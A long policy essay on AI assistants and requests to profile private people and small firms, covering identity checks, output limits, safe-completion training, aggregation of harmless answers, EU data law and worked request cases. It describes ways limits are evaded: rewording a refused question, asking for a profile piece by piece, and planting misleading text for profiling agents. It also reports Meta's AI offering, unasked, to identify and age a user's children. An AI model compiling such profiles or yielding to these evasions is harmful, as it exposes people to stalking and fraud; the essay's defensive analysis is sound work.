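Organizations ask for different kinds of proof. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy laws, found estimates that 10–71% of organizations ask for national identity cards, 15–36% for an account login and 15–31% for access to the person's email. Lauradoux and Santos (2022) complained in *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* that organizations used weak checks and that regulators' advice led to demands for unnecessary documents.

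These experiments don't justify the 5% in the example, because they measured how many organizations had a bad check, not how many impostors could beat a good one. An AI company would have one check for everybody. If it accepted blacked-out licences, word would spread and almost every fraudster could pass, but few strangers would get past the methods that defeated Pavur. Unlike the organizations he wrote to, an AI company has no legal duty to compile a stranger's profile within a month, so it can refuse when the proof looks odd.

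### When a check passes the wrong person

An abusive partner who holds the victim's phone can read the verification code, open her blog and approve a login. He may know where she keeps her passport, and he can stand over her while she takes a selfie to verify her identity. A hardware security key, a small device that people plug in to sign in, stops remote hackers, but he can take it from her bag.

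This makes verification least reliable for schedules, where turning away outsiders does little harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask for somebody's weekly schedule and 500 are hostile. Of the 500 honest ones, 400 are asking about themselves, and 360 of them pass. If 5% of the hostile requesters pass, they make up 25 of the 385 people who get a schedule, or 6.5%. But suppose 200 of the hostile requesters have the victim's phone or passwords and 90% of those pass, while the other 300 still pass at 5%. Then 195 of the 555 people who get a schedule are hostile, or 35%.

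A company could alert the target whenever someone asks to be verified as her. If Mara's former partner tried this from his own computer with an old password of hers, she might see the alert and change the password. But if he can still read her email, he could delete the alert. If Mara made the request herself, he could also learn from the alert that she is checking what he can find. A domestic violence adviser might therefore tell her to use a new account on a device he has never touched, which would make it harder for her to prove that she is Mara.

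At Harbour Dental, a receptionist who reads the administrative mailbox can verify the domain without anyone's permission. She may only be curious, or she may be helping a fraudster. The assistant could ask for a second approval from someone senior, but it would need a reliable way to tell who is senior, and the staff chart that would show this is what the receptionist has asked for.

The clinic can authorize a chart of who does which job, because it assigned those jobs, but it can't consent on its bookkeeper's behalf to a search for her home address and her children's school, even though a thorough attacker would look for them. The assistant would need the bookkeeper's own permission for that search.

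An assistant can also confirm a requester's identity and still give them information about someone else with the same name. Have I Been Pwned warns that a search for a username may return websites the searcher never joined, because someone else chose the same username. Similarly, one Mara could show a valid passport, ask in good faith what is online about her, and receive another Mara's routine. A more secure passport check would not prevent this. The assistant would need to link her to the pages it was using, for instance by having her sign in to the blog. Signing in to the blog still wouldn't show whether a court record in the same name was hers.

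The check also creates new information about the requester. Mara might have to hand over a passport and a photo of her face to find out what strangers can learn about her. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about how Anthropic would store and use such data. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are. Its contractor Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as for an appeal, and may have to disclose them in response to valid legal demands.

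Asking for an identity document can defeat the purpose of some audits. If Mara wants to know whether anyone can connect her to her pseudonym on the forum, showing her passport would create a record of that connection. Bufalieri and colleagues found that some websites demanded identity documents from users whose real names they had never known, so they had nothing to check the documents against. Mara would do better to sign in to the forum account, which proves that the posts are hers without revealing her name.

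### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies already verify some users, but for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets approved professionals use Claude with fewer interruptions from its cybersecurity safeguards. As of December 2026, it has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking weaknesses | Organizations and individuals |
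| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems to test them | Organizations only |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations only, reviewed with the US government |

Individuals prove who they are with a government document and sometimes a selfie. Organizations also supply a legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must show that its employer has a serious security programme and that its members have relevant skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm needs its own evidence, such as an industry accreditation, and separate approval to use Claude for its clients.

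Anthropic checks identity closely but relies on its customers to get authorization for each test. It said in October that it is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

OpenAI limits its trusted access programme, now called Daybreak, to systems, accounts, networks or data that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive work, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for approved organizations that carry out more advanced tests. The tiers matter more with newer models, since Blue alone does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra.

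Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this check covers a government document and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. If someone fails, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision. OpenAI also admits that it had to remove some Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process, and that those users had to apply again.

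Neither programme specifically covers profiling. Anthropic says its programme "adjusts only our cyber safeguards" and that the usage policy still applies in full. Daybreak users also remain subject to OpenAI's other safeguards and policies. This leaves a gap for security testers, who often begin by finding out which employees an attacker could deceive. An approved team could meet fewer refusals when testing Harbour Dental's computers but still have trouble getting a chart of the people who use them.

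The companies' general rules do allow for permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit users from profiling people's private or sensitive information "without their authorization". Mara could therefore authorize a friend or a domestic violence adviser to look into her exposure. But Daybreak gives the adviser no way to prove that Mara agreed, and OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions to its policies are for specific partners. The clinic's manager has a similar problem with Anthropic. He could perhaps apply for Defense Access, but it is meant for people who regularly do security work, and he only wants a single answer about his clinic.

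To extend these programmes to profiling, the company would have to check the requester's authority again for each new target, not just add a tier. A security tester who has passed every identity check may have permission to profile Harbour Dental but not Mara.

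## Limiting what the answer contains

An output limit restricts the answer for every requester. If an assistant never works out a private person's weekly movements, Mara's stalker can't get her timetable by claiming to be her, borrowing her phone or forging a letter. Mara can't get it either, so designers have to look for limits that greatly hinder attackers without much inconvenience to honest people.

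They can do this one item at a time. In the earlier example, 980 honest people and 20 hostile ones asked for Harbour Dental's payment chart. The assistant should leave an item out of the chart if

*hostile requesters × harm from the item > honest requesters × gain from the item*

Suppose that 980 honest requesters and 20 fraudsters ask for a practice's organization chart. The practice manager's name is worth 1 unit to the average honest requester and lets each fraudster do 5 units of harm, so including it produces 980 units of gain and 100 of harm. The name of the person who approves payments is worth only 0.2 units on average, because few suppliers need it, and lets each fraudster do 100 units of harm, so including it produces 196 units of gain and 2,000 of harm. A company that judged the chart as a whole would count 1,176 units of gain against 2,100 of harm and refuse, although giving only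 the manager's name would have done more good than harm.

This calculation assumes that each item does its harm separately, which is often false for profiles.

### Types of limit

The simplest limit is to leave out a whole field, such as a home address or current location, including any disguised version of it. OpenAI's Model Spec treats forbidden content written backwards, in code or in another language as though the assistant had given it directly. Similarly, an answer that says Mara lives above the only bakery on a named street contains her address, even without a house number. This rule is easy to apply because software can recognize an address or a phone number, but it misses Mara's routine unless the designer thinks to list routines as a field.

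An assistant can also give coarser detail, such as a city instead of a street or a revenue band instead of a figure. This protects people when many others fit the same description. Half a million people may live in Mara's city, but perhaps only one of them translates Finnish novels and keeps a dog. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Latanya Sweeney estimated that five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth single out 87% of people in the United States. A later estimate was 63%.

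The designer also has to fix the bands in advance. If the assistant will confirm whether a company's revenue is above any figure the requester names, each reply can halve the possible range, and ten replies can narrow it about a thousandfold.

The assistant should not name the person behind a pseudonymous account or identify a named person's pseudonymous accounts. It has to give the same reply to a correct guess as to a wrong one. If it denied wrong guesses but declined to comment on right ones, Mara's former partner could find out whether a forum account is hers by asking. People who openly publish under two names don't need this protection. The limit makes the assistant less useful to a clinic that wants to know whether a rival is writing its bad reviews, or to a reporter looking into a network of fake accounts.

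The assistant also shouldn't infer sensitive traits, such as someone's health, religion or sexuality. If Mara has written that she is a Quaker, the assistant can mention it where it matters, but it shouldn't guess her religion from the places she visits. Even a wrong guess could hurt her. Anthropic bars users from inferring people's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data, which would cover a photograph of Mara's face but not her writing. Designers worried about stalking and fraud should also rule out less obvious inferences, such as whether someone lives alone or is in debt.

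An assistant can describe an organization by its roles instead of naming its staff. In a large company, a fraudster who learns that the accounts department approves payments still doesn't know which of 30 people to write to. At Harbour Dental, the team page names the only practice manager, so mentioning her role is almost the same as naming her. For an organization this small, the assistant would do better not to say which role controls payments, and to direct suppliers to its billing address.

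### Exposure reports and self-run audits

An *exposure report* describes which kinds of facts people can find, where they can find them and how to remove them, without repeating the facts. It suits a self-audit well because Mara already knows her own routine and needs to know how other people can learn it.

According to Chen and colleagues, people in Mara's position want to learn what is exposed, which sources it came from and how serious the risk is. After their audits, volunteers stopped posting on the platforms that revealed most about them and began unlinking their accounts, and some got pages taken down. But these volunteers had seen the facts themselves, and the shock may have helped move them to act, so the study doesn't show that a report without the facts would work as well.

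If the assistant hasn't checked a requester's identity, its exposure report should name the site and the kind of post, such as posts about regular journeys, and leave the requester to find the posts. If the report instead linked to the six posts that together reveal Mara's routine, a stalker could read them in five minutes rather than having to read through two years of her blog.

Mara can do this much faster than a stranger because she knows about the choir, the Thursday train and the neighbour who takes the dog. She can search her blog for those words and edit the posts the same evening. A stranger doesn't know which words to search for. A former partner knows some of these details, but probably not the habits she has formed since they separated.

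An assistant can also teach the requester to run the whole audit herself, without searching for the target at all. It might suggest that she search for her name together with each town and employer, look at her accounts while signed out, and ask relatives what they have posted about her. A hostile requester would get the same instructions but would still have to do the searching, and that effort protected Mara before assistants existed. However, if the requester is Mara, she may miss a pattern that an agent would have found, especially if other people published part of it.

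### Limited answers to the four requests

For the request to collect Mara's public writing, a limited answer could read:

> The essays on Mara's blog about translating humour, dialect and working with living authors are the best introduction to her style. Her website lists her published translations and has a contact form for new work. I've included only professional writing under her own name.

Under this limit, the publisher loses very little, perhaps some personal posts in which Mara's prose is looser. The fraudster who wants to imitate her also gets most of what he needs, because the essays show him how she writes. He does not get anything she wrote under other names, or the details of her current projects that he would need for a convincing false invoice.

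For Harbour Dental's staff and payments:

> Harbour Dental has about 40 staff, including dentists, hygienists, receptionists and administrators. The team page names the people patients are likely to deal with. Suppliers can send invoices and billing questions to the address on the contact page. This answer does not identify who approves payments. A clinic can check what outsiders could work out by reviewing its job advertisements, staff biographies and any supplier pages that mention it. It should also confirm every change of bank details by calling a number it already has.

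The manager doesn't find out whether an outsider could identify the approver, so he has to review those pages himself. The fraudster doesn't get the approver's name or a supplier to impersonate. He also doesn't learn whether the name can be found, and learning that it can might have encouraged him to keep looking.

For Mara's weekly schedule:

> This answer leaves out a private person's movements. Mara's website lists her public readings. Anyone checking their own blog can search it for days of the week, station names, clubs, and mentions of who looks after their home or pets. Older copies of an edited post may remain in search results and archives, but the blog's owner can ask for those to be removed too. Anyone worried about a particular person can ask a domestic violence service for help with a safety plan, and it is safer to search on a device that person has never used.

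Mara has to spend an evening searching her blog instead of receiving a finished timetable. Her stalker doesn't get one either, though he could use the search terms himself. The terms would save him a little thought, but they are still worth giving because they are fairly obvious and Mara may be too frightened to think of them.

For Harbour Dental's finances:

> Harbour Dental's latest filed accounts show revenue of €4.1 million and a small profit. It had enough short-term assets to cover the bills due within a year. It has filed on time for the past five years, and the public register shows no court judgments against it for unpaid debts. The accounts are several months old, so a supplier offering a lot of credit should also ask for trade references.

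These figures are invented. The answer gives exact figures because a revenue band would be less useful to the supplier and would hide nothing from an extortionist, who could read the same accounts. The answer leaves out the clinic's current cash position, its insurance limit and the date of any large payment. Of these, the supplier would miss only the cash position, which it can request directly.

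### Safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe-completions, a similar method that OpenAI uses to train its models. OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made them sensitive to wording. When asked for technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance, the older model o3 fully answered a neutral version of the question but refused a more suspicious version that asked for the same figures. An attacker could therefore get the figures by rewording the question.

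The new training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In the second, it writes answers and two other models score each one from 0 to 1. One scores how well the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy. The other scores how helpful it is, either because it does what the user asked or because it serves the user's needs in some other way. Then

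*reward = helpfulness × safety*

With invented scores, four possible answers to a request for Mara's schedule would earn these rewards:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full timetable | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Advice on finding revealing posts | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same advice, plus the days she is usually away | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

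Multiplying helpfulness by safety trains the model to favor useful advice over a bare refusal, and either of them over the timetable. But a slightly less safe answer can still earn a higher reward if it is more helpful. Here, the answer that includes Mara's days away earns the most, and it would earn less than the plain advice only if its safety score fell below 0.67. The method therefore depends on a safety policy that classes revealing someone's routine as a serious disclosure.

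Both scoring models also receive the prompt, so the request can still affect the score. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, the model should also refuse politely if a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, even when it could give someone else the same general information. For other requests, the policy's test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. Because those models differ in many other ways, they also trained a smaller pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, the new method made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when it was plainly harmless or malicious. Safe answers to harmless and unclear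 prompts became slightly more helpful. Safe answers to malicious prompts, where the model now offered alternatives instead of only refusing, gained more than one point on a four-point helpfulness scale. The remaining mistakes were also less severe.

These results are encouraging for output limits in general but provide little evidence about profiles, because more than half of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing and private data was only one of several other topics. The helpfulness scores also leave out unsafe answers, so the two models' averages don't cover exactly the same prompts.

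OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to safe completion in September 2025. A month later, *DUAL-Bench* (2025) reported that safe completions were still rare among models that read both images and text. The GPT-5 family did best, averaging 7.9%. Its smallest model had the highest rate but was the least stable when the researchers altered the inputs.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test that bears more directly on profile requests, gave 20 models 115 tasks, each in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. It scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 1 and counted unsafe answers as 0. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average across all 20 was 0.42. Privacy was one of the two areas, out of seven, in which models were least likely to stay safe across all three versions of a task. The models also gave relatively little safe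 help with ambiguous privacy requests.

The researchers then sorted the answers to ambiguous requests by approach. Answers that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were often unsafe, because they could still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with it in concrete detail were unsafe much less often.

For Mara's schedule, a general answer might be that she goes out one evening a week and travels on one weekday. This is vaguer than a timetable, but a stalker would still learn that there is a pattern to look for. This evidence suggests that advice on finding revealing posts is the better choice, because it changes the task. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models chose their own approach to each request and may have found safer tasks mainly where the danger was easiest to avoid. Also, Anthropic's Claude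 Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and was one of the models tested.

### Rules on personal data at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to withhold people's private or sensitive details, even those anyone could find online. This is a root rule, so neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. Mowshowitz's comparison contains no sign that the October 2026 edition relaxed it.

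The rule still lets an assistant help users find people who are looking for customers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for estate agents who specialize in homes in Plano, Texas. The assistant should list some with their contact details, and refusing on privacy grounds is a violation. Similarly, the assistant can share the business email that Mara publishes to attract clients, but not her home address, even if a data broker sells it.

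OpenAI also wants the assistant to cite sources for personal data when possible. A citation helps the requester notice that a court record belongs to someone else with the same name. But it can also lead the requester to details that the assistant left out, if the cited page contains them.

The rule on data that users supply is harder to apply to profiles. When a user uploads a file such as the alumni directory, the assistant should assume that the user has the right to share it. The assistant may summarize, translate or classify its contents, but it may not add restricted information that is missing. For example, if the directory has no phone number for some alumni, the assistant may not look for one.

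Suppose Mara's stalker pastes in two years of her blog posts and asks for a timetable of her routine. OpenAI allows work on uploaded data because the user already has it, but that reasoning fails here because he doesn't already have her routine. The rule's wording doesn't clearly settle the case, since the assistant would use only text he supplied but would infer something private that the text doesn't state. A company should let people reformat what they upload but still apply its limits on inference. Those limits also make honest audits harder, since Mara might paste in the same posts to check what they reveal about her.

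Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from collecting or soliciting private information without permission, including "non-public contact details", health data and confidential or proprietary data. Its clause on confidential data could also cover Harbour Dental's unpublished accounts or its insurance limit, whereas OpenAI's privacy rule protects only people. OpenAI's rule is clearer about leaked facts, because it applies even when they are online. Anthropic's policy doesn't make clear whether Mara's private phone number is still "non-public" once it appears on a broker's website.

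Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the company's usage policy to assistants that browse and act for a user. It restates the ban on tracking people without consent and also bars users from having agents compile personal information into profiles based on "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances". Read literally, "personal circumstances" could include whether Mara lives alone, but also many harmless facts about her career.

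### Profiles assembled from harmless answers

A patient attacker can try to get around these limits by asking for a profile in pieces. Mara's stalker could ask what she has written about singing, then which choirs are in her town, then when each one rehearses. Each answer would pass as a lookup, and he could combine them himself.

An assistant could counter this by keeping a list of what it has already given out about each target and checking what someone could do with each new answer combined with that list. It should look for dangerous combinations, such as a private person with a place and a recurring time, or an employee with the power to pay a particular supplier. The number of facts is a poor measure, because a workplace and a finishing time are more dangerous than a list of 20 essays. In the choir example, the assistant would decline to give the rehearsal times. It would sometimes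 refuse harmless requests this way, because a reader of Mara's essays might just want to join a choir.

A series of small disclosures about a person needs a limit on the total. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets such a limit mathematically. An organization adds random noise to the answers it gives from a database, and each answer has a parameter, ε, that caps how much it can reveal about any one person. These caps add up, so *k* answers reveal at most *k × ε* in total, and the organization stops answering when the total reaches a fixed limit. An assistant that quotes a blog adds no noise, so it can't offer the same guarantee, but it should still limit how much its answers reveal in total.

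A count within one conversation fails as soon as the stalker opens another. A count across his whole account lasts longer, but it requires the company to keep a record of whom each user looks up. That record is also sensitive, since it might show that Mara has been checking where her former partner now lives. The company could reduce this risk by storing only the kinds of facts it gave out and deleting the record after a few weeks. Neither OpenAI's privacy rule nor Anthropic's guidance for agents sets a count of this kind.

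The company can also apply limits while the agent searches. An agent looking into a private person could skip people-search sites, leave dates and places out of its notes, and never search for the owner of a pseudonym. It then never compiles a timetable that it would have to leave out of the final answer. Profiling is easier to recognize at this stage, because 40 searches for the same woman's name look like profiling even if the user's request sounded innocent.

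These limits have to be built into the search system. Chen and colleagues added a refusal instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, but it did little to stop the profiling. A company that runs its own search tool can remove home addresses from the results before the model reads them, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing how it is being used. The company can't do this when someone connects the model to a different search tool.

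### Defences at the source

The target can change what there is to find, but only to a limited extent. Chen and colleagues tried adding text to personal pages to distract a profiling agent or feed it false facts. Their best success rate was 0.23%, so Mara shouldn't rely on this.

Deleting a post works better if the person can also get the copies removed. Archives and mirror sites often keep copies, and the researchers describe incidents in which AI tools kept showing profiles after people had deleted the original posts. Five of the ten social platforms they reviewed used people's published posts for AI inference. A good exposure report should therefore cover copies as well as originals.

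Other publishers control much of the material. A photograph can carry hidden data about when and where someone took it, and a PDF can contain its author's name. In one test, seven of the 49 images that IcebergExplorer collected still had such data, and 15 of 49 PDFs exposed the author and the software that produced them. Platforms could remove this data when people upload files. Chen and colleagues also suggest that websites stop linking a person's accounts automatically, and that public announcements use initials where a full name isn't necessary. The researchers didn't test how much these proposals would reduce profiling.

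### Profiles that nobody requested

All of these limits assume that someone has asked for a profile. In September 2026, Meta's built-in AI suggested a profile to a user who hadn't asked for one. Dupré (2026) reports in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, had posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her two young daughters. Robins hadn't named the girl in the video, and she told Dupré that none of her posts on the account named her children.

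When Robins looked at the video on Facebook, the AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" She tapped it, and the answer named both daughters. The AI then suggested asking how old they were, and worked out their ages from birthday posts and birth announcements. Most of the information seems to have come from relatives, including a grandmother who had posted a newborn picture of one girl. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) adds that, by Robins' account, the AI displayed a message about pinpointing her location. Meta said that it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the issue behind the prompts.

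Robins, who documented her experience with screenshots, didn't have to think of a question or write one, which shows how little effort a profile can take. Hers is only one user's experience, so it doesn't show how often the AI offered such questions.

An assistant should never start a profile of a private person unasked. Answering profile requests is justified because most requesters have a good reason, but someone who hasn't asked has given no sign of needing an answer. Suggestions also create many more profiles. If 10,000 people watch a video of a child, perhaps five would think to ask an assistant who the child is. If the app suggests the question and one viewer in 50 taps it, 200 people get the answer. Most of them would only be curious, which doesn't benefit the child, and a few may be dangerous.

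The same rule should cover the offers assistants often make at the end of an answer. An assistant can reasonably offer to check for court judgments after summarizing Harbour Dental's accounts, but it shouldn't offer to find out where Mara lives after listing her essays.

An app could usefully warn Robins before she posts, without being asked, that other people's public posts make her daughter easy to identify. The warning would go only to Robins and wouldn't need to include the girl's name.

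## How the three methods compare on difficult cases

An assistant should give Harbour Dental's address to anyone who asks, because patients need to find the clinic, but it should not give out Mara's home address. The same kind of information can be harmless for one target and dangerous for another, so an assistant has to consider who the target is before it considers who is asking.

### Types of target

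A private person has the strongest claim to be left alone. Few strangers need to know anything about her beyond what she publishes, and she has no press office or security staff to deal with people who seek her out.

Public officials have to answer for their votes, spending and outside income, so an assistant should help people who ask about those. Officials' home addresses need more protection than most people's because they make enemies through their work. In July 2020, a lawyer who had argued a case before US federal judge Esther Salas and compiled a dossier on her family went to her house in New Jersey, shot her son dead and wounded her husband. In 2022, Congress passed a law that lets federal judges demand that websites and data brokers remove their home addresses.

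A sole trader such as Mara is both a private person and a business. Her business address may be her flat, and her turnover is her income. The assistant shouldn't treat everything about her as business information just because she runs a business.

Criminals can defraud a large company, but profiling its employees carries further risks because people have homes and families and can be followed. Employees also differ in how much scrutiny they have accepted. A chief executive who signs the annual report has accepted some, while a junior accountant at the same company has not done so just by taking the job.

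### People and companies in EU law

According to its preamble, the GDPR protects "natural persons", meaning human beings, but doesn't cover data about "legal persons" such as companies, including their names and contact details. The law therefore covers Mara's revenue, because she has no company separate from herself, but not Harbour Dental's.

The names of a company's staff are personal data too. In *Mgr. L. H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), the Czech health ministry had released certificates for COVID-19 tests but blacked out the names and signatures of the people who signed for the companies. The Czech court was inclined to think these details belonged to the companies. The EU's Court of Justice held that they were the signatories' personal data, even though the signatories had signed as part of their work. It left the Czech court to decide whether other contact details were linked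 to identifiable people, so a general office number might not count as personal data.

By this reasoning, a chart of Harbour Dental's 40 staff is 40 small profiles. The chart can still be legal, because the GDPR lets people use personal data without consent for a legitimate interest, unless the interests of the person described outweigh it. A supplier who wants to know where to send an invoice has such an interest. But the balance can differ for each person in the chart, since a practice manager whose name is on the team page has less privacy to lose than a bookkeeper whose name isn't published anywhere.

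Company records can also contain personal details. In a 2024 case before the Court of Justice, Bulgaria's registration agency had refused to erase someone's details from a company document on the public register. An assistant that summarizes a company's filings should report the figures and leave out any home addresses.

The GDPR also exempts "purely personal or household" uses of data, such as keeping an address book. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *What is the household exemption?* that the exemption ends if someone uses the data for business or makes it public. The Court of Justice had already taken the same view of publication in *Lindqvist* (6 November 2003), a case about personal data posted on a website.

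The Court reads the exemption narrowly. In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, a Czech man had put up a camera after repeated attacks on his home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone fired a catapult at a window, the recording helped identify two suspects. One of them questioned whether the camera was lawful, and the data protection office found that it wasn't. The Court ruled that the exemption did not apply because the camera filmed a public space, but added that the law could still take account of the man's interest in protecting his family.

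The camera ruling suggests that Mara's former partner couldn't defend a timetable of her week as his own private business, the way he could an address book, because he would be recording someone else's movements outside his own home. But the ruling doesn't settle a case like his.

Even if the exemption covers him, it doesn't cover the AI company. Under the preamble, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal use. A controller decides how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on a controller's behalf. *Data subjects as controllers*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, nevertheless describes a possible gap. Many private chatbot users would be exempt, and under an opinion from Hamburg's data protection authority, the provider would not have to answer people's requests about what users type or what the chatbot replies. Nobody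 would then be responsible to the person described. That is hard to accept when an assistant searches the web for a named woman and writes up the results, because the company supplies both the search and the text.

The definition of personal data will probably stay as it is. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that in October 2026 national governments agreed to keep the current definition in their position on a package of GDPR amendments. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

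### Seven requests

The table puts seven requests through each method used alone, then gives the combination that seems to work best.

| Request | Asking the purpose | Verifying ownership | Limiting the answer | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stalking victim wants to know where the stalker now lives | Helps her, and helps a stalker who claims to be the victim | Fails her, since he won't give permission | Withholds the address; fails a victim who can't get it another way | Limit, with help getting a court order delivered |
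| A tenant checks a landlord | Adds little to an answer from public records | Fails tenants whose landlord objects | Gives ownership, licences and judgments; fails a tenant who needs an address for legal papers | Limit, plus the legal route to the address |
| A journalist examines an executive's finances | Fails a reporter who must keep the story quiet | Fails the reporter and warns the executive | Gives pay, shareholdings and court cases; fails if the story is in private debts | Limit based on the executive's public role |
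| Someone checks a date for safety | Helps her, and helps a stalker who invents a date | Fails anyone afraid of how the date will react | Checks the date's public claims; fails if the danger isn't on record | Limit, plus safety advice |
| An employer screens an applicant | Narrows the search to the job, if the employer is honest | Works with the applicant's permission; fails applicants who can't afford to refuse | Gives the professional record; fails to catch some undisclosed problems | Permission and limit |
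| A security tester has a letter of authorization | Can't tell the tester from a fraudster | Works if the company confirms the letter; fails testers when nobody replies | Describes weak points without names; fails a tester who needs names for a realistic test | Verification for company facts, limit for staff's private lives |
| A relative seeks a lost sibling | Helps the relative, and helps an abuser with a moving story | Fails the relative, since nobody can ask the sibling first | Withholds the address; fails siblings who would both be glad | Limit, plus a tracing service |

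In five of the seven cases, the requester is an honest outsider who can't easily get the target's permission. An assistant that relies on verification alone turns all five away. Only the employer and the security tester can reasonably expect the target to agree.

The stalking victim has the best reason in the table for wanting an address, but she is easy to impersonate. A man looking for a woman who has fled from him can write, as a real victim would, that his stalker has moved and that he is frightened. A court order would be better evidence, but some abusers obtain orders against their victims.

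Victim-support guidance suggests that many victims don't need their stalker's address. *Need Help Today?*, from the US stalking resource centre SPARC, advises victims to call the police if they are in danger, keep a log, save evidence and find a local advocate, but its list doesn't include finding the stalker's home.

A victim may need the stalker's address because someone has to deliver a protection order to him. *How to Get a Protection Order Served on an Abuser*, on the website DomesticShelters.org, tells victims to bring the court his current address, workplace and hours, if they can get these safely. It recommends searching social media and discreetly asking mutual friends about his work schedule. An assistant that withholds his whereabouts is therefore withholding information that advisers tell victims to look for.

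But she has other ways to get the order delivered. Oregon's courts let a victim file in the county where the unwanted contact happened, so she can file without knowing where he lives. In Arizona, according to AZ Court Help's *FAQ*, she can keep the order and have it delivered once she learns the address. Police often make about three attempts, and then she can hire a process server, whose job includes tracking people down. She has to pay, though the court may make him reimburse her. A process server also starts from a court order, which a stalker with an invented story doesn't have.

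An assistant can explain all this at once and help her list what she already knows about him. It should also mention a danger she may not expect. WomensLaw's *How can I be as safe as possible* warns that if she is in hiding, filing a case may reveal her county to the abuser. Most US states have programmes that let her give a substitute address.

Some victims mainly want to know where they won't meet their stalker. In England and Wales, *Information about the Victim Contact Scheme* says they can ask for an exclusion zone in an offender's release conditions. The UK government's *World-first crackdown to restrict offenders’ freedom and give it back to victims* (August 2026) announced a stricter version for October, under which probation officers can confine some serious offenders to a small area and victims have a say in its boundaries. Either restriction can make a victim safer without telling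 her where the offender lives, but neither helps the many people whose stalker has never been convicted.

A request to find a lost sibling also calls for an intermediary. The person searching may not know whether the sibling lost touch by accident or left on purpose. The Salvation Army's family tracing service in Britain looks for missing relatives but doesn't reveal where they are without their permission. An assistant can suggest a service like this and help write the first letter.

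A tenant may need the landlord's address to bring a claim over a broken boiler. In England, a tenant can write to whoever collects the rent to ask for the landlord's name and address, and the recipient must provide them within 21 days. The assistant can draft that letter. Before signing a lease, it helps to know whether the landlord owns the flat, has any licence the area requires and has lost cases against earlier tenants. These facts are about the landlord's business, so the assistant can look for them without asking why the user wants them.

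Someone vetting a date wants to know whether he is dangerous, which public pages rarely show. The assistant can check whether his stated job and employer match his professional profile, and can look for reliable reports of violence, taking care that they are about the same man. It should add that finding no such reports doesn't mean he is safe.

Police in England and Wales use all three methods when people ask about a partner's violent past. They ask what the concern is and warn that malicious lies can lead to prosecution. They check the applicant's identity, normally at a meeting. If they decide to disclose anything, they share only what someone needs to stay safe, and leave no written copy. When a worried parent applies about a daughter's boyfriend, the police usually tell the daughter instead of the parent. The process can take 28 days, which is too slow for someone checking on a date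 a few days away. An assistant also can't follow the full process, because it has no officers to meet the applicant.

Journalists' rules help to set the limit on what the assistant should collect about the executive. The Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics* says that private people have more right than public figures to control information about themselves, and that lawful access to a fact doesn't justify publishing it. The executive's pay, share sales and other directorships bear on how the company is run, so the assistant should collect them. Medical bills are usually irrelevant to that. Reporters are supposed to seek a response before they publish, so the executive will learn of the story eventually, but a permission check would reveal it before the reporter had finished.

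Permission is a normal part of hiring, and US employers need it in writing before they buy a background report on an applicant. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the rules for such reports. Permission alone is weak protection, because an applicant who needs the job will agree to almost any search. The limit therefore has to keep the search to professional matters even when the applicant has agreed.

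Anthropic adds a safeguard after the search. If an employer uses Claude to rank or reject applicants, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the applicants must be told that AI was used. Research that isn't itself the recommendation is exempt, so the rule may not cover a summary of an applicant's public writing, though it would cover a score out of ten. The same safeguard applies when landlords evaluate applicants, but not when tenants research landlords.

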